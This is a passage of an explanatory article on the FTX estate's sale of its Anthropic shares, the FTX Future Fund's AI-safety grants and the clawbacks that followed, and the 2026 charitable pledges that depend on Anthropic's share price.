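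Even $43 billion is only a value on paper. The estate's 445 million shares would have equaled more than half of the 825 million that Anthropic offered in its initial public offering, and selling them all at once would have driven the price down. Large existing shareholders usually also have to agree not to sell for some months after a listing. The shares fell 9% on the second day of trading, which would have cut the stake's value by almost $4 billion.

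Gulf News also reported a claim by Hussain Sajwani, founder of the Dubai property company DAMAC, that his Anthropic stake was worth about $3 billion. The newspaper presented this as the result of a $50 million bet. DAMAC paid $50 million for about 1.67 million of the estate's shares, after Sajwani's chief investment officer called him at 11:30 one night with a couple of hours left to bid. Those would now be 16.7 million shares, worth $1.6 billion at $97.17 each. The price would have to be about $180 for these shares alone to be worth $3 billion.

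Sajwani said he had bought more in every round since but did not disclose how much he had spent, so the $3 billion may include those purchases. *Forbes* puts his whole stake at $1.9 billion, nearly three-quarters of it from the FTX estate. That makes the shares he bought from the estate worth about $1.4 billion, which is in line with the share price after its fall and still roughly 30 times what he paid.

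### Whether the estate should have waited

Bankman-Fried criticised the bankruptcy administrators over the sale in the *New York Times* interview published three days before the shares began trading. He has complained for some time that they sold FTX's best assets too early and too cheaply, and the Anthropic shares are his best example. In March 2025, nine months after the second sale, Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $61.5 billion, more than three times the highest figure reported when the estate was selling. Dilution would have taken away only part of that gain.

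Other sales by the estate have also looked bad in hindsight. According to Basis Desk's summary of a report by the crypto news site Decrypt, the estate sold a stake in Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, for the $200,000 it had cost. SpaceX later reportedly agreed to buy Anysphere at a valuation of $60 billion. The estate also sold between 25 million and 30 million tokens of the cryptocurrency SOL at about $64 each. The tokens were locked, so the buyers could not trade them freely for years. The sale looked like a serious mistake when SOL reached $293 in January 2025, but much less so by 20 November 2026, when the price had fallen to $68.50.

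Ray's job was to repay people who had lost access to their savings, and they stood to gain little if the estate kept its Anthropic shares. The plan limited them to the petition-date value of their claims plus 9% annual interest, and by early 2024 the estate already expected to pay those claims in full, so most of the gain from a sharp rise in the shares' value would have gone to others. If the shares had become worthless, the estate would have had $1.3 billion less to distribute, about 12% of what it owed customers and other non-government creditors.

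In a US bankruptcy, money left over after creditors have received their claims and interest normally goes to lower-ranking claims, such as government penalties, and then to shareholders. The first few billion dollars of a surplus might have reached FTX's customers, because the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US regulator, had agreed to put its $4 billion claim behind theirs and use the money to compensate victims. The rest would normally have gone to the owners of FTX and Alameda, who were Bankman-Fried and the venture capital funds that had backed the exchange. The US government would have sought Bankman-Fried's share under the $11 billion forfeiture order, and might have passed some of it on to victims. Customers would also surely have demanded a better plan if they had expected a $40 billion surplus.

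The estate could have kept some of the shares, or offered creditors a choice between cash and a stake in Anthropic. A choice would have suited customers who were used to risky investments and didn't want to be cashed out at 2022 prices. But it would have been hard to arrange, because Anthropic could restrict transfers of its shares and was unlikely to want many thousands of FTX customers as shareholders. Keeping the shares on behalf of all creditors would have meant making another investment with customers' money and delaying part of their repayment until at least November 2026, four years after FTX halted withdrawals.

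## What the collapse did to AI-safety funding and reputations

Bankman-Fried's businesses funded AI safety in two ways, which accounts of the collapse often conflate. They bought shares in Anthropic for $500 million. They also funded grants through the FTX Future Fund, his programme for long-term risks, which mostly gave money to researchers and charities and got nothing in return. After FTX failed, the estate could sell the shares to repay creditors. Many grantees had already spent their money on salaries and offices, and the estate could only ask them to repay it.

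The investment was also nearly four times what the Future Fund had given to all causes by the middle of 2022, and about 25 times what the fund had given to work on AI.

### The Future Fund's grants

The Future Fund opened at the end of February 2022, four months after Alameda bought its Anthropic shares. It planned to distribute at least $100 million that year, and its staff thought they could in principle spend up to $1 billion. Most of the money came from Bankman-Fried, with contributions from Ellison, Wang and Singh. Nick Beckstead ran the Fund, and his small team included William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism.

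The team wanted to learn how to give away large sums quickly. It gave more than 100 outside "regrantors" budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars. It checked their choices mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually approved them within 72 hours. It also held an open call, which drew more than 1,700 applications in three weeks, and its staff chose some grants themselves. The table shows the figures after four months, from *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead and colleagues, 2022). The AI figures for staff-led grants come from subtraction, and the totals are slightly off because of rounding.

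| Route | Grants and investments | Amount | Of which AI | AI amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31 million | 60 | $11 million |
| Open call | 69 | $26 million | 15 | $5 million |
| Staff-led | 25 | $73 million | 1 | about $4 million |
| Total | 262 | $132 million | 76 | $20 million |

AI received about 15% of the money, less than the effective altruism movement ($34 million) or work on pandemics and recovery from catastrophes ($30 million). The true share was probably somewhat higher, since some of the money for the movement helped people heading for careers in AI safety.

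Many of the AI grants paid for one person's time or a single event. Thomas Kwa got $37,500 for research, and $50,000 went to a contest on finding hidden triggers that make a neural network suddenly change its behaviour. A nine-week summer course in machine learning and AI safety for up to 100 students got as much as $490,000. The larger grants included $1.5 million to Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, for theoretical work on alignment, and $5 million to the research group Ought to build Elicit, a research assistant based on language models.

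By September the Fund had reportedly committed about $160 million, including about $30 million for AI safety. Its whole team resigned on 10 November, the day before the bankruptcy. They wrote in an open letter, quoted in Fortune (2022), that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor." People who had left jobs or hired staff because they were promised a grant became, at best, unsecured creditors competing with FTX's customers for repayment.

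### Who gave money back

Grantees who had already been paid risked having to return the money. US bankruptcy law lets an estate demand the return of payments (a clawback) made in the two years before the filing if the company was insolvent when it paid and received nothing of similar value in exchange. All of the Future Fund's grants fell within those two years. Anthropic had given shares in exchange for its $500 million, but a charity gives a donor nothing comparable, so even one that had acted in good faith might have to repay.

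The largest known settlement was with Effective Ventures, a pair of charities in Britain and the United States that then housed several of the movement's main organisations, including the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours. In late 2023 they announced that they had paid the estate $26.8 million, the full amount they had received from FTX in 2022. The British charity paid $4,246,503 of this, according to a Charity Commission report that habryka quoted on the movement's forum, so the American one paid the other $22.5 million.

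Little of this was AI-safety money. Most of the American charity's portion had been meant for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview Philanthropy, another grant-maker, and about $750,000 was for the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports individual AI-safety researchers among others. The estate also acknowledged in court papers that suing the many small recipients to whom the money was passed on would have cost more than it was worth. Some of these recipients were students who had received a few thousand dollars for a summer's reading.

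The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety, had received $1.25 million in FTX funding. ARC wrote in *Funding from FTX* that the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and it set the money aside. In 2024 it returned the grant to the FTX estate, minus legal and administrative costs. ARC called this an easy decision because it had spent little of the money and had other supporters. It thought the moral question was harder for groups that had already spent their grants on projects they would not otherwise have started.

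Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where much of the discussion of AI safety takes place. It had received around $4 million, and by November 2022 it had spent almost all of it on those sites and on shared offices. Lightcone says that it offered the estate a large part of its remaining assets, and that the estate refused, made no counter-offer and then went to court. The estate says Lightcone ignored its messages. They eventually settled. According to a passage that the forum commenter CinnasVerses reproduced, Lightcone said that Jaan Tallinn, who had led Anthropic's Series A, helped it pay.

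The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, received at least $6.5 million in 2022. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) describes the estate's motion for a subpoena to see the payments and any contracts behind them. It is unclear whether the Center has returned any of the money. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a small funder, gave back all it had received.

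### How other funders responded

After the collapse, the field depended heavily on Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), which distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In November 2022 it paused most new commitments in AI safety and other long-term causes and invited applications from groups that FTX's failure had left short of money. It lifted the pause in January 2023 but set a higher bar for grants. Moskovitz's wealth had shrunk because shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, lost almost two-thirds of their value in 2022.

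The higher bar also hurt people who had never dealt with FTX. A funder with a fixed budget ranks projects by how much good it expects from each dollar, then funds them in order until the money runs out. When a second funder disappears, its best projects join that list and displace lower-ranked ones. A researcher with a modest proposal could therefore lose out in 2023 to someone the Future Fund would have paid.

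Strong organisations with connections at Open Philanthropy did well. In November 2022, Open Philanthropy gave ARC $1.25 million in general support, the same amount as an earlier grant that ARC had just decided to set aside. Neither organisation has said publicly that the new grant replaced the earlier one, though the sum and the timing suggest it.

Rough estimates put philanthropic spending on AI safety in the early 2020s at around $100 million a year. If that is right, the loss of the Future Fund's roughly $30 million was serious, perhaps a quarter or a third of a year's funding, but the remaining donors could largely replace it within a year or two. The loss of expected money was much bigger. Founders had planned new organisations in 2022 assuming that a donor willing to spend up to $1 billion a year would still be there when they wanted to expand.

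The collapse also left the field with fewer large donors, which still affected some groups years later. In late 2024 Lightcone sought about $3 million to cover the following year, and blamed a "shifting funding landscape" in its appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation had narrowed the causes it would support that year, and groups working outside those causes had few other funders to turn to.

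### The charge against effective altruism

Bankman-Fried was much closer to the movement than donors usually are. At 20 he had set out to "earn to give", a path the movement recommended, which meant making as much money as possible in order to donate it. Leading figures in the movement praised him in public, and one helped to run his Fund. Caroline Ellison told the jury that he considered himself a utilitarian and did not think rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" fitted into that view. Critics conclude that a philosophy of maximising good consequences gave him an excuse to gamble with other people's money.

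MacAskill and others replied that they had always warned against doing harm for a greater good, and that fraud is a terrible strategy even for someone who cares only about consequences. This is a reasonable defence of the movement's ideas but a weaker one of its leaders, because *Time* reported in March 2023 that former Alameda employees had warned several of them about Bankman-Fried's conduct years before FTX collapsed.

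Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its links with FTX. The firm interviewed dozens of people, read tens of thousands of documents and messages, and found no evidence that the charities' staff or trustees had known about the fraud. Effective Ventures did not publish the report, citing confidentiality and legal privilege. It conceded that knowledge of a crime was not the only concern. It has since tightened its checks on donors and begun turning its projects into independent organisations, so that a scandal or lawsuit at one would be less likely to endanger the rest.

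### The charge against Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's opponents in the American debate over AI regulation began citing its connection to Bankman-Fried. Strom (2026), a conservative commentator, called him the company's "spiritual (and financial) godfather" in a headline. He argued that Dario Amodei and the groups campaigning for AI-safety rules all came out of effective altruism, shared financial interests and were "for all intents and purposes, a clan." He also reproduced an Innovation Council post that accused Amodei of copying Bankman-Fried's tactics to win a "regulatory monopoly." Bankman-Fried had lobbied for crypto regulation while FTX was growing, and the group was suggesting that Anthropic wants rules only a large company can afford to follow.

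Alameda did supply most of Anthropic's early money. Many people in AI safety do know one another through effective altruism, and several of the field's main donors were also early investors in Anthropic. But the history of the shares doesn't support the argument about regulation, because who bought Anthropic's stock in 2021 doesn't determine whether a rule on AI is good or whether it favours the company.

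Anthropic's defenders point out that it took no part in the fraud and gave Bankman-Fried no votes or board seat. He has had no financial interest in its success since the estate sold the shares. The estate made a large profit on them, so the deal turned out better for FTX's customers than the grants did. It is still uncomfortable that Anthropic's founders owe part of their fortunes to Alameda's money, while the customers whose deposits may have supplied some of that money had no share in the gains after the sale.

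Anthropic's leaders have kept some distance from effective altruism. In March 2025 Daniela Amodei told *Wired* that she was no expert on it and did not identify with the term, which she thought rather outdated. Many readers found this hard to accept because her husband, Holden Karnofsky, had co-founded Open Philanthropy and by then worked at Anthropic. A month later Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, told an audience that he had got to know Dario Amodei when they shared a car to an event as doctoral students. According to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, they spent the drive discussing how to investigate thoroughly which charitable causes could do the most good. Effective altruism was built on that question, though Kaplan did not mention the movement in the remarks Pollard quotes.

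The denials of a link with effective altruism seem partly due to Bankman-Fried. Before November 2022 such a link helped an AI company recruit and raise money, but afterwards it gave opponents an easy line of attack. The founders could also share the movement's interests without belonging to it, and a company of 5,300 people will contain many views.

### The gifts promised in 2026

Anthropic's flotation has created a possible source of charitable money many times larger than the Future Fund. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three channels. The company has put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. About half its employees have joined a scheme in which Anthropic matches the shares they pledge to charity, at three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. The seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their holdings. The table values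 these shares at $87.64 each, the closing price on 23 November 2026. The employee figures are based on a TechCrunch estimate.

| Source | Value | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | 846.8 million shares contributed, no timetable for gifts |
| Employees' pledges | about $21 billion | many cannot give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's matching shares | about $49 billion | depend on the employees' gifts |
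| Co-founders' pledges | about $118 billion | not legally binding |

Published figures for the founders' pledge range from nearly $80 billion to $112 billion because they value the same shares at different prices. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, used the last private price, and the Associated Press used the $83 at which Anthropic sold shares to the public. The founders have not decided when or to whom they will give, and Anthropic describes the pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Most of their shares may stay locked up until November 2027.

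Payments so far are tiny by comparison. Anthropic has promised $50 million to nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the first $500,000 has gone to a food bank, a shelter and other local causes. It has committed $200 million to studying and easing AI's effects on jobs, and $150 million to a fellowship that places people at nonprofits to help them use AI. This year it has given $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. That is more than the Future Fund ever gave to AI safety.

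Nobody has said how much of the new money will go to AI safety, and the Public Benefit Fund may not contribute much. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) lists safety research among the work the company does in-house, because it also has commercial value, and suggests that the Fund might make large donations to traditional nonprofits or give money directly to particular groups of people. Dario Amodei has written that he fears "wealth concentration that will break society", which also suggests a focus on helping workers and the poor. Anthropic has ruled out using the Fund's shares for lobbying or political donations.

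Employees are a more likely source of funding. Observers quoted by Pollard expect nonprofits connected to effective altruism to see some of the biggest increases. If employees gave 1% of the $21 billion to AI safety, that would be $210 million before the match, about twice what all donors together spent on the field each year in the early 2020s.

### Depending on one company's shares

Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity that researches wild animal welfare, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. The new money fits that lesson in one respect, because thousands of employees can each decide where to give and a single resignation letter could not cancel all their grants.

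These donors' wealth, however, is in the same stock. In the four days after TechCrunch put the company's and employees' commitments at $156 billion, a fall in the share price reduced them by $12 billion. Anthropic is a real business with publicly traded shares, so a collapse like that of FTX's token, FTT, is very unlikely. But a bad year for AI companies could halve the field's expected income just after researchers had hired staff. Older funders would lose money too. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, but the nonprofit's wealth still rises and falls with the company's value.

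A group can limit this danger by selling donated shares immediately and asking for several years' funding in advance. Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid. AI-safety organisations test Anthropic's models, criticise its policies and press for laws that would bind it, and a damaging report could make their donors poorer. Even without threats from donors, researchers might choose a different subject or soften a conclusion, and donors prefer people who share their belief that Anthropic is a force for good. The founders will also keep their power over the company as they give, because each can give away 98% of their shares and still help direct a block of 50.1% of the votes on most matters.

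Taking the money may still be justified. People who joined Anthropic because they feared AI may be more willing than most donors to pay for criticism of it, and many worthwhile projects would otherwise go unfunded. Bankman-Fried's grants paid for useful research, whatever his motives. The conflict of interest would matter less if other donors gave enough to keep the main watchdogs independent of Anthropic's shareholders. Coefficient Giving is expanding, but its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July 2026 that he did not expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role" in the coming growth of philanthropy.
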